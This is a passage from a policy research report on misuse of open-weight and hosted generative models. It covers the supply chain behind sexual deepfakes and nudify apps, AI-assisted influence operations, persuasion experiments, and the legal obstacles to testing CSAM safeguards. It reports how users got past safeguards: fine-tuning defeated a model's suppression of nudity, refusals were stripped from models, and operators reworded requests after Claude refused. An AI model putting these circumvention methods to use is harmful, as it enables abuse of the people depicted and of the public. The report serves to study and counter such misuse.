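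The largest gap in the evidence, which Black Forest Labs itself points out, is that the evaluation did not test models modified by fine-tuning or with an adapter. The company expects its safeguards to increase the expertise, data and computing needed to modify the model. That is plausible, since a model trained on little nudity and then trained not to produce it gives an attacker less to start from. But Co-Erasing also looked strong until someone fine-tuned it. There is now good evidence that violations are much rarer when people use FLUX.2 as published, but only the company's expectation that the safeguards will hinder people who modify it first.

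Licences fill little of this gap. Three of the five models have a non-commercial licence, and the company says it releases its most capable models on terms that prohibit unlawful use and require filters. The two smallest have the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets people use and change software for any purpose. When those two run on a home computer, their safeguards are almost entirely the ones built into the weights.

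### What developers disclose

Black Forest Labs is unusual in having published anything of this kind. Kamachee and colleagues examined what the developers of ten popular open-weight video models had reported about safeguards against sexual misuse. They read the technical reports and licences, wrote to every developer and received one brief reply.

| Measure | Models for which the developer reported it, out of ten |
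|---|---|
| Filtering sexual content from training data | 2 |
| Suppression, unlearning or resistance to tampering | 0 |
| Tests for sexual output | 2 |
| Tests for sexual output after fine-tuning | 0 |
| Staged release | 0 |
| Licence terms against NCII | 5 |

Developers that reported safeguards mostly gave little detail about them. Only two reported filtering data. Alibaba did so in a single sentence about Wan, and CogVideoX's developers said by email that they had used filtering and tests but did not describe either. Only the report on Nvidia's Cosmos describes testing for sexual content and CSAM in any detail. The most common safeguard was a licence clause, which is the least effective measure once the weights are public. Stable Video Diffusion's licence has two sections on NCII, but the model is still among those that people use disproportionately for sexual videos.

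A developer that publishes nothing about its safeguards may still have built some. Kamachee and colleagues read only English-language material, and several of the developers are Chinese. A company may also keep quiet because disclosing its weaknesses would draw criticism that its less open competitors avoid. *Haste Makes Waste?* likewise observes that developers of image models usually disclose little about their training data. Outsiders therefore cannot connect a model's later misuse with what its developer did or failed to do. The best comparison available is still the one between the three generations of Stable Diffusion, although other causes confound it.

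The lack of tests after fine-tuning is harder to excuse than the other gaps, because modified versions account for much of the misuse of open-weight models. Such tests are also feasible. Before OpenAI released an open-weight language model in 2025, its researchers fine-tuned it for harmful purposes to estimate the worst that others could do with it.

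## Model-sharing platforms and apps built on released models

Someone who wants a sexual image of a colleague can upload her photograph to a website and pay for the result, without downloading or retraining a model. The site's operator runs the model, and the customer may never learn which model it is or that the developer's licence forbids this use.

### From the developer to the user

Kamachee and colleagues describe a supply chain that starts with a few developers and ends with very many users. A developer publishes a model's weights on a sharing platform, such as Hugging Face or CivitAI. Modifiers download them, train versions that are better at generating sexual content and upload the results, which other people may modify again. App operators then run these versions for the public. Skilled users can instead run a model on their own computers.

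People who modify models mostly share small add-on files. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) reports that 80% of the celebrity models it examined on CivitAI were tagged as LoRA adapters. The number of deepfake models on CivitAI and Hugging Face rose sharply in August 2024, when Black Forest Labs released its first FLUX model, the forerunner of FLUX.2. By one count, cited in *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026), people had published almost 35,000 deepfake variants of open models, most of them sexual. People who cannot find a suitable version can pay for one. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (2026) describes CivitAI's bounty system, in which users post paid requests with a description and reference images.

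The figures suggest that people who use model versions made by others far outnumber those who make their own. CivitAI reported that its users trained 446,000 adapters in 2024 and downloaded 600 million images and videos, or about 1,350 for each adapter. The research firm Graphika counted more than 24 million unique visitors to 34 providers of synthetic NCII in September 2023. Not every visitor bought an image, but a very large number of people would have to run models at home to match that audience.

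Each stage of the chain gives someone a chance to regain some of the control that the developer lost by publishing the weights.

| Stage | What happens | Who can intervene | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Publishes the weights | The developer, by building in safeguards before release | It cannot change copies that people already have |
| Sharing platform | Stores models and adapters | The platform, by removing files and banning uploaders | People can upload the files elsewhere |
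| Modifier | Trains and shares new versions | Police or regulators, if they can identify the modifier | The modifier may be anonymous |
| App | Runs a model for its customers | The operator, by checking requests and users | The operator may profit from abuse |
| App's suppliers | Provide servers, payments, downloads and advertising | Each supplier, by refusing service | The operator can disguise the app or change supplier |
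| Home copy | Runs on the user's own computer | Nobody else sees the requests | No provider can switch it off |

### Ten families of video models

To find out which models people use for sexual videos, Kamachee and colleagues looked on Hugging Face for general-purpose video models from 2024 or later. Ten families had more than 10,000 downloads in the month before 8 October 2025. They then explored over 50 websites, apps and chat groups, but most did not show how many results a search returned. They chose six Reddit forums (three general and three sexual), CivitAI, and a site that archives CivitAI's content.

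On Reddit, the researchers searched each forum for the models' names and recorded the number of hits. On CivitAI and the archive, they counted models with the adult-content filter off and then on, and classed those that appeared only with it off as sexual. They also counted videos on CivitAI by the model that made them. Each cell of the table gives a model family's share of all sexual hits, then its share of all other hits.

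| | Wan 2.x | Stable Video Diffusion | The other families |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 40% / 16% | 46% / 24% | 14% / 60% |
| Models on CivitAI and the archive | 62% / 41% | 8% / 9% | 30% / 50% |
| Videos on CivitAI | 94% / 91% | Not counted | 6% / 9% |

Two families, one from Alibaba and one from Stability AI, therefore account for 86% of the sexual hits on Reddit and 70% of those on the model-sharing sites. This is partly because the families are popular in general. Wan was used to make 94% of the sexual videos on CivitAI, but also 91% of the non-sexual ones. Dividing the first share by the second corrects for this, and a ratio above 1 means that a family is used for sexual content more than its general popularity would predict.

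Wan is the only family with a ratio above 1 on all three measures. Kamachee and colleagues name three others as disproportionately used for sexual content, but the evidence on these is mixed. Stable Video Diffusion's ratio is 1.90 on Reddit but 0.89 on the model-sharing sites, and another family's ratio ranges from 0.04 to 2.33.

None of these figures measures NCII. Searching for NCII raises legal and ethical problems, and the people who make it tend to hide, so Kamachee and colleagues assume that a model's use for sexual content in general indicates its use for NCII. But a model could be good at generating invented adults and bad at preserving a real person's face. Some sexual videos are also cartoons, although the researchers saw no sign that any of the ten families specialised in them. Searches for a model family's name can pick up irrelevant posts. A search for the Cosmos family, for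 example, could find pictures of outer space, which would make its use look less sexual than it is. CivitAI had also banned models of real people several months before the count, so the adult content left on the site was probably a poorer guide to NCII than before.

The proxy can be very misleading, as a comparison with xAI's hosted video generator shows. The generator accounted for 12.7% of sexual hits on Reddit, with a ratio of only 0.58, when Kamachee and colleagues collected the figures in November 2025. A few weeks later, users were mass-producing NCII with Grok's image editor, a different tool from the same company. The count of sexual videos did not predict this misuse.

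### CivitAI's ban as a test of friction

If small obstacles deter many people from making NCII, removing models from the most convenient site should reduce the abuse even when copies survive elsewhere. CivitAI provided a test in May 2025, when it banned models designed to depict real people. According to 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*, the site cited pressure from payment processors and new laws in the United States and Europe. 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off* reported that from 23 May, CivitAI could no longer take credit cards for memberships or for the currency users spend on generating images.

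CivitAI's users had expected the ban and were already organising an archive. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that they re-uploaded more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face. Hugging Face's policy forbids sexual content made without explicit consent, but the company was slow to enforce it. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* describes a model for making sexual images of an actress with a teenage appearance. The model had been available for almost five months by July 2025, so somebody must have uploaded it before CivitAI's ban. Transformer sent Hugging Face links to the models it had found, and the company removed some of them. It did not ban the handful of users who seemed to have uploaded most of the collection, although this would have taken far less work than reviewing thousands of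 files.

*Monet* (2026), a study of image models tailored to harmful services, found a similar movement a few weeks earlier. CivitAI tightened its content rules on 23 April 2025, and a large number of these models then appeared on a less moderated site. New uploads to CivitAI fell only from 451 in April to 446 in May. These figures are weak evidence about the ban on real people, because CivitAI announced it later in May, but they show that the April rules did not quickly discourage modifiers.

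Four modifiers put politically sensitive Chinese phrases into the descriptions of 12 models so that a stricter platform might automatically remove any copy a rival uploaded there.

The most direct evidence against the effectiveness of making access harder comes from *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (2026). It examined activity on deepfake forums around the time CivitAI changed its rules, Britain stepped up enforcement of its online safety law and a leading deepfake website closed. Users moved to other sites, in one case before the changes took effect. In five of the seven communities studied, the sections for sexual deepfakes grew faster than the platform's other sections. The study concludes that the pressure changed where and when people took part but did not reduce demand.

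That conclusion fits the committed users who post on such forums. It is less certain for casual users, because growth on the surviving sites does not show how many people gave up when their usual site closed. A teenager who used CivitAI once and found nothing on a second visit would leave no trace on a forum. The archive also preserved old models, but they were harder to find and run than before, and new ones became harder to host. A second large sharing site restricted sexual models and models of celebrities under the same financial pressure, and 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* reported that creators were running out of easy places to host them.

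A year later, in May 2026, Kamachee and colleagues searched the two main platforms, CivitAI and Hugging Face, for terms that people often associate with AI-made NCII and CSAM, and still found more than 29,000 models. Some of the terms are ordinary words, so many of these models may be harmless.

### Hugging Face as a host

Hugging Face also runs models through Spaces, a feature that lets anyone publish a small app for others to use in a web browser, so visitors can use an open-weight model without downloading it. *Unmoderated by Design* (AI Forensics, 2026) tested the nine models behind the highest-ranked image-editing Spaces by asking each to undress a woman in an AI-generated picture. Each model received one plain request with no tricks, and seven complied. ChatGPT and Gemini refuse this kind of request, according to *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* (Stan,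 2026).

US senator Margaret Hassan cites a wider AI Forensics review of nearly 500 Spaces in a letter to the company (Joint Economic Committee, 2026). Only 3% showed any evidence of checking the finished images, and none checked the prompts or the uploaded photographs.

AI Forensics also published its own Spaces, without advertising them as sexual, and recorded what people requested. Of all requests, 73% were sexual, and 83% of the sexual requests (about three-fifths of the total) sought to undress or otherwise sexualise a person. Women were the targets in 95% of these cases. Nearly 7% of the sexual requests involved a minor. These figures measure attempted NCII more closely than search hits do, because the researchers could see the requests, though not whether anyone had consented. People whom ChatGPT has turned away have a particular reason to try an unmoderated Space, so the figures do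 not describe users of image editors in general.

Hugging Face has reportedly acknowledged a "gap" in the safeguards that some developers of these tools adopt, but said it was technically unable to filter prompts or scan outputs across the whole platform. AI Forensics responded in August with a prototype that instead tests each Space and flags those that can produce NCII. Hugging Face could then remove or restrict the flagged apps without reading every user's requests. Files that the company stores but does not run would need another method, such as screening adapters without producing images.

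### Nudify apps

A nudify app takes a photograph of a clothed person and returns a sexual image. *The Malicious Technical Ecosystem* (2025) counts more than 200 such services built on open-source models, and says that people with no technical skill can use them within minutes. The face-swapping tools that dominated before diffusion models required considerable expertise, according to *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026). The same paper describes the first systematic audit of commercial nudify services, which covered 20 websites and found features ranging from undressing a person to showing them in sexual positions. *It Takes a Forum* (2026) reports that many services run as websites or Telegram bots and take payment in credits.

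The operator of an app built on a released model can remove the model's safeguards once for all its customers. If this takes an expert 10 hours, it is a serious obstacle for one person working alone, but divided among 100,000 customers it is about a third of a second each. The operator also has a commercial reason to keep improving the model, because customers who pay for each image will leave if too many attempts fail.

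The operator of a nudify app has all the powers of a host but little reason to use them against NCII, because an account that makes nude images of 30 different women probably belongs to one of its best customers. The app is therefore as convenient as a hosted model but, like a modified open-weight model, lacks safeguards.

Hosting an app exposes its operator in ways that a home user is not exposed, because the app usually depends on other companies for its servers, web address, payments and new customers. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* includes cloud companies, domain-name services and the firms that handle logins among the suppliers that keep these apps running. If one of them withdraws, every customer of the app may lose access at once.

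### Payments, app stores and advertising

CivitAI gave up a whole category of models under pressure from payment firms, which shows how much influence those firms have. In 2025, 47 state attorneys general wrote to Visa, Mastercard, PayPal and three other payment services, asking them to find sellers of deepfake NCII tools and remove them from their networks. Pressure from payment firms can affect more than NCII tools, however. The second sharing site restricted pornographic models in general, including those that depict nobody real. Sellers who lose card payments can also turn to cryptocurrency, though that may put off casual buyers.

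App stores have more direct control because they review each app before the public can download it. Apple and Google both prohibit nudify apps. In July 2026, San Francisco sent the companies cease-and-desist letters about eight apps in Apple's store and five in Google's (TechSpot, *San Francisco warns Apple and Google to stop profiting*, 2026). Apple removed several apps after the legal action (Pal, *Apple is finally removing AI apps that can digitally undress anyone*, 2026).

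Many more were still available in October. Tech Transparency Project's *How Apple and Google Make It Easy for Kids* (2026) tested both stores using four accounts for an imaginary 13-year-old boy, two with parental controls. Both stores blocked the most obvious search terms, but other searches led to 135 apps that could undress people or put them into sexual images. Parental controls made little difference because the stores base age ratings on developers' descriptions of their own apps. Together, the apps had 5.5 billion downloads and $3.9 billion in revenue. Those totals cover everything the apps do, and an average of 41 million downloads per app suggests that popular general-purpose editors account for much of the total. Apps removed from a store still worked on phones that already had them, so cutting off existing users would require action against the operator or its servers.

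Some operators also hide the forbidden feature from reviewers. Tsai (2026), in *Nudification Guidelines and Terminating Developer Accounts*, quotes a WIRED investigation of more than 400 connected apps and web domains, many of which posed as everyday services such as language lessons. Once installed, these apps contacted a server that determined whether the user saw the innocent version or the explicit one. Arriving through an advertisement on a Meta platform appeared to be one trigger for the explicit version, so a reviewer who opened the app directly might see only the innocent one.

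Apple removed 19 of the network's apps, according to AppleInsider's *Hundreds of AI apps were part of a network* (2026). It had already tightened its rules on hidden features in October, three days after the Tech Transparency Project asked it for comment. Tsai is sceptical, since the old rules also banned these apps and pre-publication review cannot catch an app that changes its behaviour afterwards. Repeated checks from ordinary users' phones, including visits through advertisements, would be more likely to catch such apps.

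Advertising brings in customers who might never have looked for a nudify app. OECD's *YouTube and X Drive Millions to AI Nudify Apps, Enabling Deepfake Abuse* (2026) summarises research by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which found that YouTube and X directed more than 5.7 million users to such apps between December 2025 and March 2026. Meta's platforms ran at least 11,000 advertisements for them in 2026, according to Indicator's *Meta ran at least 11,000 ads for AI nudifiers this year*. More than half of these, 5,909, promoted domains or publishers that Indicator had already reported to Meta. Meta could have stopped those by checking new advertisements against the names Indicator had reported, without having to judge images or establish consent.

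## Disinformation: when ordinary text is the product

The operator of a political campaign in Kenya asked Claude, Anthropic's language model, to write tweets in batches of exactly 50 that would look like spontaneous remarks by ordinary people. Many of the tweets praised a minister for stopping a rise in electricity prices. The operator used the same template, word for word, to promote retail brands. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes this case and eight other influence operations, which are deceptive attempts to sway public opinion, usually while hiding who is behind them.

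A filter that checked one of these tweets would find nothing to block, and one that checked the whole request might classify it as marketing. Someone who wants a sexual image of a colleague usually has to bypass a safeguard, but a propagandist can often get the text just by asking for it. In that case, the chance r that one request succeeds is close to 1, and Q, the number of attempts needed, is 1 on every access route.

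Disinformation is also easy to produce. A small language model can rewrite a news story with a political slant, and many people own a computer that can run one. A false article does harm only if people read it, whereas a sexual image of a real person can hurt that person as soon as one other person sees it.

### Where model access is the limiting step

An influence operation needs more than text. The table divides the work into six steps, with examples from Anthropic and from *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025), a study of a Russian network by the security company Recorded Future.

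| Step | Example | What limits the operator |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | About 70 fake news sites published at least 8,913 articles | Very little, since small open-weight models can do it |
| Translation | A Russian network added Turkish, Ukrainian and Swahili | Probably the model's quality in less common languages |
| Images and video | A Bangladeshi operator had Claude write 1,500 image prompts, probably for use in other companies' models | The safeguards of the image or video model |
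| Fake accounts | A platform aimed at Malaysian voters ran about 1,000 accounts on X | Social networks' checks and removals |
| Distribution | A radio station in the Central African Republic broadcast Russian talking points daily | Having an audience already |
| Persuasion | An Iranian opposition network held live chats in a real activist's name | People's attention and trust |

Access to a model seldom limits who can produce a paragraph of English, but it could limit who can produce a realistic video of a politician or good prose in a less common language.

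A Russian operation allows an unusually clear comparison of the effects of distribution and content. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) reports that a ChatGPT user linked to the Rybar media network generated seven tweets with a single prompt, and that investigators found six of them on six different X accounts. A tweet posted by an account with over 600,000 followers received more than 150,000 views, while one posted by an account with 827 followers received 57. The larger account had roughly 730 times as many followers and got about 2,600 times as many views. The same model wrote all the tweets at the same time, so its quality cannot explain the gap, although the tweets differed in wording and there were only six.

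### CopyCop and its self-hosted models

CopyCop, a Russian network, is the best-documented case of an influence operation that runs its own models. Recorded Future concludes that John Mark Dougan, an American living in Moscow, very likely operates its websites with support from a Moscow organisation and Russian military intelligence. An earlier Recorded Future study (2024) found that the network was very likely copying real news articles and using generative AI to give them a partisan slant. CopyCop set up more than 300 websites between January and September 2025, most of them posing as local news outlets in countries such as France, Germany and the United States.

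Several clues indicate that CopyCop no longer depends on a Western provider. Some of its articles still contained the model's remarks to its user, including one that gave its knowledge cutoff as January 2023, which fits an open-weight model from Meta reasonably well. At a round table in Moscow in January 2025, Dougan complained that there were no very good models for amplifying Russian news and mentioned an "uncensored" version of Meta's model. He also described asking the state news agency TASS for articles to fine-tune models on. A French television interview later showed code on Dougan's screen for running a model locally. The Washington Post and the US Treasury have reported that Russian military intelligence helped pay for the servers.

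Together these clues make self-hosting very likely. Recorded Future also names two derivative models that CopyCop may be using, but this is closer to a guess, because Recorded Future chose them partly for being the most popular uncensored versions.

CopyCop's output was somewhat worse because the network ran its own model. Removing a model's refusals can make it worse at following instructions, and CopyCop's model sometimes failed to return articles in the format its operators had asked for. One "exclusive" about a planned Russian attack ended with the model's note that its rewrite aimed "to provide a clear and concise summary". Such mistakes help investigators identify the sites, and a better model would probably make fewer of them. But the mistakes did not stop CopyCop from publishing large numbers of articles.

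Most of that text was filler, meant to make a site look like a working newspaper until its operators needed it for a fabricated story, rather than to persuade anyone. Of 35 new sites aimed at Americans, 29 had only republished rewritten news when Recorded Future examined them. The stories that spread typically involved forged documents, deepfakes or fake whistle-blowers, and pro-Russian influencers promoted them. Two influencers posted identical text within 20 minutes of each other.

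Recorded Future considers CopyCop's impact significant compared with other Russian networks, and reports that its stories regularly attract real engagement. Anthropic traced the 70 fake news sites in the table to a French advertising agency that seemed to be working for paying clients. The agency used Claude, a much stronger model than CopyCop's, published in about 20 languages and had more than 250 fake accounts to comment on the articles, yet most of its output attracted little visible engagement. CopyCop did better with a weaker model, and it had established promoters that the agency lacked. The two cases also differ in that CopyCop has state backing and Anthropic removed the agency's account early.

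### What hosts refused and whom they banned

In mid-October 2025, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who became Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. At the end of the month, the user asked it to polish a status report on the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT's help. The refusal therefore delayed the operators by about two weeks at most.

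The campaign still failed to find an audience. OpenAI found YouTube videos with single-digit views, and the most-viewed image on one art-sharing site had 108. The operators reported that social networks removed almost 200 of their accounts within days. Those removals probably hindered the campaign far more than ChatGPT's refusal did, though the material might have failed anyway.

The same user's reports described a much larger programme that had 300 operators in one province and used locally run open-weight models, most of them Chinese. OpenAI, which competes with the companies that make those models, could not confirm their use. The user had every reason to make the programme look successful, yet according to one report, fewer than 150 of the more than 50,000 posts one unit had made on Western platforms, or 0.3%, had received over 300 shares or comments.

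Some operators use hosted models even when they could use open-weight ones. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups, both probably Chinese, that used ChatGPT to write posts against American data centres and tariffs. They reached it through virtual private networks because OpenAI does not offer its models in China. OpenAI could not determine why they chose an American model, but convenience and better English are plausible reasons. As long as some operators prefer hosted models, the hosts can catch them.

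The main advantage of hosted access here is that the provider can catch disinformation operations early. A social network usually notices an operation once its posts are circulating, but Anthropic may see operators choosing targets and drafting material before then. Anthropic banned the French agency before the fake sites had built a real audience.

Other operators kept going longer. The one in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts and used a program called "fake_news_3.py", which requested 15 headlines and three invented stories at a time. Anthropic counted at least 1,500 headlines, which implies about 100 batches. When Claude refused to name real people in the Central African Republic as militants, the operator attributed the claims to anonymous sources instead. The operators of the Malaysian platform toned down their wording after refusals until they could continue building it.

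That platform's operators also used Claude to build software that profiled voters in all 222 Malaysian constituencies and managed the fake accounts, for example by making new ones behave normally for a while before using them. A stronger model is more likely to make a difference to this engineering than to writing posts, which is easier. A provider that watches only for false articles would miss this use.

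Anthropic and OpenAI both use the Breakout Scale to compare how far operations spread. It runs from 1, for content confined to one community on one platform, to 6. Anthropic put the Kenyan campaign in category 1, and the French agency and the Malaysian platform in category 2. The operation in the Central African Republic reached category 4 because a radio station and local news outlets carried its material. OpenAI put the two campaigns about data centres and tariffs in category 1.

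OpenAI placed two operations from its February report at the low end of category 4, although their Facebook pages had few followers. Both had got articles into real news outlets, one in Argentina and the other in Africa. The African articles were often credited to a scholar who supposedly had a doctorate from Bergen but does not seem to exist, and OpenAI found 53 articles under that name. Good writing may have helped, because editors had to find the articles worth publishing. Checking the author's identity would have exposed the deception.

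### Why the published cases are a biased sample

A provider can detect only the operations that use its own models. For example, OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) concerns accounts that used ChatGPT to promote a self-described "expert community" based in Israel. If the operators had used a downloaded model, OpenAI would have had no accounts to ban and might never have known about them. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) draws on information from Google's own model, Gemini, as well as the group's responses to security incidents and other research. In May it described a shift to "industrial-scale" use of generative models, but that description covers adversaries in general, including hackers.

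Outside researchers usually see only the finished text, which rarely reveals what model produced it. They learned about CopyCop's models because the operators left mistakes in their articles and Dougan talked in public, which a more careful group would avoid.

Suppose 100 operations use hosted models and another 100 use self-hosted ones. If providers detect 40 of the first group and researchers identify the model in five of the second, the public record will show eight times as many operations using hosted models, although the real numbers are equal. Some operations also belong in both groups because they use each kind of model for different tasks.

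The sample is also biased on audience size. When a provider stops an operation early, the audience it records is small partly because it intervened. Operators who hide well may reach more people and never appear in a report. Anthropic also selects its most notable and novel cases, and says that they are not typical. The threat reports are good evidence of what operators attempt and how particular campaigns fared, but they cannot show whether hosted or open-weight models contribute more to disinformation.

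### How well open and hosted models persuade

Experiments can compare models under the same conditions. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested 19 language models on 76,977 British adults. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with a model instructed to persuade them, and rated it again. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. A model's effect is the difference in average agreement between the people it was instructed to persuade and a control group.

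Larger models were more persuasive, and a tenfold increase in the computing used for initial training was associated with a gain of about 1.6 points. The gap was larger, at 3.5 points, between two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o that differed only in their later training.

The most important result for access is that optimising an open-weight model with 8 billion weights for persuasion made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, a much larger hosted model. The open-weight model is of the same family and size as the ones CopyCop probably uses. It moved opinions by about 6 points before the optimisation and about 9 points after. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that people with limited computing power could build highly persuasive systems and avoid the safeguards on hosted models.

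This conclusion is less straightforward because the small model matched a hosted model with a hosted model's help. At each turn, the small model wrote at least 12 possible replies, and a version of GPT-4o chose the one it predicted would be most persuasive. The researchers had trained that version on 56,283 conversations through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. Someone could try to train an open-weight model to choose the replies, but the researchers did not test this, and it would still require data from thousands of real conversations. Fine-tuning the open-weight models directly on about 9,000 persuasive conversations, which requires no hosted model, produced no significant gain.

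The same method works without access to a model's weights, because it only selects among finished replies. It added about 0.6 points on average for the hosted models. An even simpler technique, telling a model to use facts and evidence, raised the average effect from 8.3 to 10.6 points. Anyone who can type a request can use it.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared the persuasiveness of hosted models and people in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 participants. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, who helped choose the topics, had paid time to prepare and could win up to £1,000. The models still beat them by 4.6 points. In a separate test, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to charity. Professional fundraisers raised the average donation by about 7 pence, and the model raised it by 21 pence.

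The models' advantage seems to come from how much they can write. They averaged 294 words per reply and answered almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited a model to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Open-weight models can also write long replies quickly, but this study tested none, so it does not show that they would beat experts too.

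Most of the effect faded. Among participants recontacted after five to ten months, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. About four and a half months after the charity test, neither the model nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

### False claims, requested or not

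Hosted models also make false claims without being asked to lie. In the 2025 experiments, an automated fact-checker, whose ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers, judged 81% of 466,769 claims from the conversations accurate. Accuracy fell when models were set up to be more persuasive. For example, 62% of claims by the March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate when its instructions emphasised facts and evidence, compared with 78% under other instructions.

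Hackenburg and colleagues also told a large open-weight model to invent information. The share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points, and the model did not become more persuasive. Across the experiments, a higher number of claims predicted greater persuasion, and false claims had no additional effect. A safeguard that removed every falsehood might therefore leave a propagandist's model almost as persuasive as before.

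It would still protect people from believing false claims, which they did not do well on their own. In the 2026 study, the share of false claims in a conversation was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with whether participants thought their partner had lied or made things up. People also felt they had learned as much from false claims as from true ones.

### The dispute over production and distribution

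Sceptics argue that better text does little harm because text was already plentiful, attention is scarce and people's opinions are hard to shift. The threat reports fit this view, and so does a comparison of reach with persuasiveness. A campaign's effect depends on the number of people it reaches multiplied by how much it changes each one's mind. The optimised open-weight model was 1.5 times as persuasive as the original, while the most-viewed Rybar tweet had about 2,600 times as many views as the least-viewed. Hackenburg and colleagues similarly say that, for digital content in general, exposure varies far more than persuasiveness.

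They also acknowledge that their experiments are hard to reproduce outside a survey. Participants were paid, and their conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes, which is more time than most people would give a stranger's political argument. The data-centre campaign focused on a real public concern, electricity prices, and linked to genuine news stories, but hardly anyone responded.

AI can also help distribute disinformation. The software for the Malaysian platform automated much of the work of running a thousand accounts, which would otherwise need staff. But social networks can remove such accounts, and Anthropic found no evidence that the platform had reached real communities. The published cases contain little evidence that automated accounts are succeeding in reaching people.

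A second reply concerns persuasion tailored to the individual. In the 2025 experiments, giving a model information about the participant, such as age, party and initial opinion, added less than half a point on average. That seems to favour the sceptics, but this comparison tested only whether a stranger argues better with some personal information. An operation can instead exploit a personal relationship.

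The operators of the Iranian opposition network had Claude study about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist, imitate the activist's style and hold live political conversations with the activist's contacts inside Iran. As far as Anthropic knows, the contacts did not realise they were talking to an AI-assisted account. The network did not have to attract followers, because the contacts already trusted the activist's account. No evidence shows whether the conversations changed the contacts' minds, and neither the survey experiments nor the view counts of public posts measure this kind of influence.

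Fraud also suggests that some people will talk to a machine for longer than sceptics expect. OpenAI banned a group, probably in Cambodia, that used social media advertisements to send Indonesian men to a chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist. Automated and human-written messages then led them towards fake dating services and ever larger payments. OpenAI estimates that the scheme was likely defrauding hundreds of victims a month. But these men wanted what the chatbot seemed to offer, which is seldom true of the targets of political propaganda, and the scheme relied heavily on advertisements to reach them.

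The sceptics are probably right about operators who start without an audience, who gain little from a better model or more text. Production matters more to operators who already have an audience. Anthropic found staff and contractors of Russian state media using Claude to write articles, headlines and voice-over scripts for established outlets, at a pace that would normally need a whole team. A ban takes away that help, but an organisation with a broadcaster's budget can hire writers or run an open-weight model instead, so withholding access slows these operators without stopping them.

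### Cost per person reached or persuaded

A refusal rate would record ChatGPT's response to the plan against Takaichi as a complete success, although the campaign went ahead. A more useful measure is what a campaign pays for its effect. The simplest version divides the total cost by the number of real people reached. To include persuasion, let C be the total cost, N the number of people reached, a the share who pay enough attention to be influenced, and s the average change in their agreement, in points on the 100-point scale. The cost of moving one person by one point is then

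C / (N × a × s)

Suppose a campaign costs $10,000 and reaches 100,000 people, 1% of whom talk to its chatbot. If the chatbot moves them by an average of 6 points, the total shift is 1,000 × 6 = 6,000 points. The table shows how three changes would affect the cost.

| Situation | Total cost | People reached | Average change | Cost per person reached | Cost per point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original campaign | $10,000 | 100,000 | 6 points | $0.10 | $1.67 |
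| Operator gets a more persuasive model | $10,000 | 100,000 | 9 points | $0.10 | $1.11 |
| Host bans the operator, who spends $1,000 on running an equally persuasive open-weight model | $11,000 | 100,000 | 6 points | $0.11 | $1.83 |
| Social networks cut the campaign's reach by 90% | $10,000 | 10,000 | 6 points | $1.00 | $16.67 |

The ban raises the cost per point by 10%, while the loss of reach multiplies it by ten. The ban could matter more with other figures, for example if the only available open-weight model wrote poorly in the audience's language. Unlike a refusal rate, the cost per point would reflect that difference.

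Model access is likely to be a small part of an ambitious campaign's budget. The Rybar-linked user asked ChatGPT for help with several plans for influence campaigns in Africa, one of which included local agents and large public events. The most ambitious plan had an estimated annual budget of up to $600,000.

The change in opinion should also be measured more than once. If only 14% of the change remains after several months, as in the 2026 study, the original campaign's cost rises from $1.67 per point to about $12 per lasting point.

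No single company has all the data needed to calculate how much a ban hinders an operator. An AI provider can see what an operator asked for, but cannot see what happens to the material after it leaves the model. A social network can estimate how many real people saw it. Public view counts are not a reliable measure because they can include artificial views. On the Malaysian platform, operators could set the number of artificial views each target should receive, and one request was for a million. Estimating how much the material changed opinions takes an experiment with a control group. Providers and social networks already exchange the names of suspicious accounts, but they would also have to share data on reach before anyone could calculate a ban's effect.

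## Testing safeguards when the output is illegal to make

Since 2 December 2026, a company whose image generator could foreseeably produce CSAM has needed safeguards that demonstrably prevent this, or make it sufficiently unlikely, before offering the generator in the European Union. The obvious way to show that the safeguards work is to have skilled people try to make the material and fail, but in many countries they would be committing a crime. Suriyakumar, Sekhari and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluation without Generation* that several jurisdictions, including the United States, outlaw even a failed attempt, whatever the tester's motive.

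Releasing a model without testing it carries legal risks too. Mojica-Hanke, Goger and colleagues (2026), in *Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers*, analysed German law through scenarios in which a user makes CSAM with someone else's model. Two public prosecutors and two legal scholars led the legal assessment. They concluded that the user is normally the main offender, but that an independent developer, a researcher or the legal representative of a company may also be liable for supporting the offence. These people can be liable only if they acted with at least conditional intent, which roughly means accepting that the crime might happen. The model's purpose, the quality of its content moderation and any features for sharing images may affect whether they are liable.

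If a developer's own test shows that a model can produce CSAM and the developer releases it without fixing the problem, the test result may help a prosecutor prove that the developer knew what the model could do.

### The American position and the Stanford proposal

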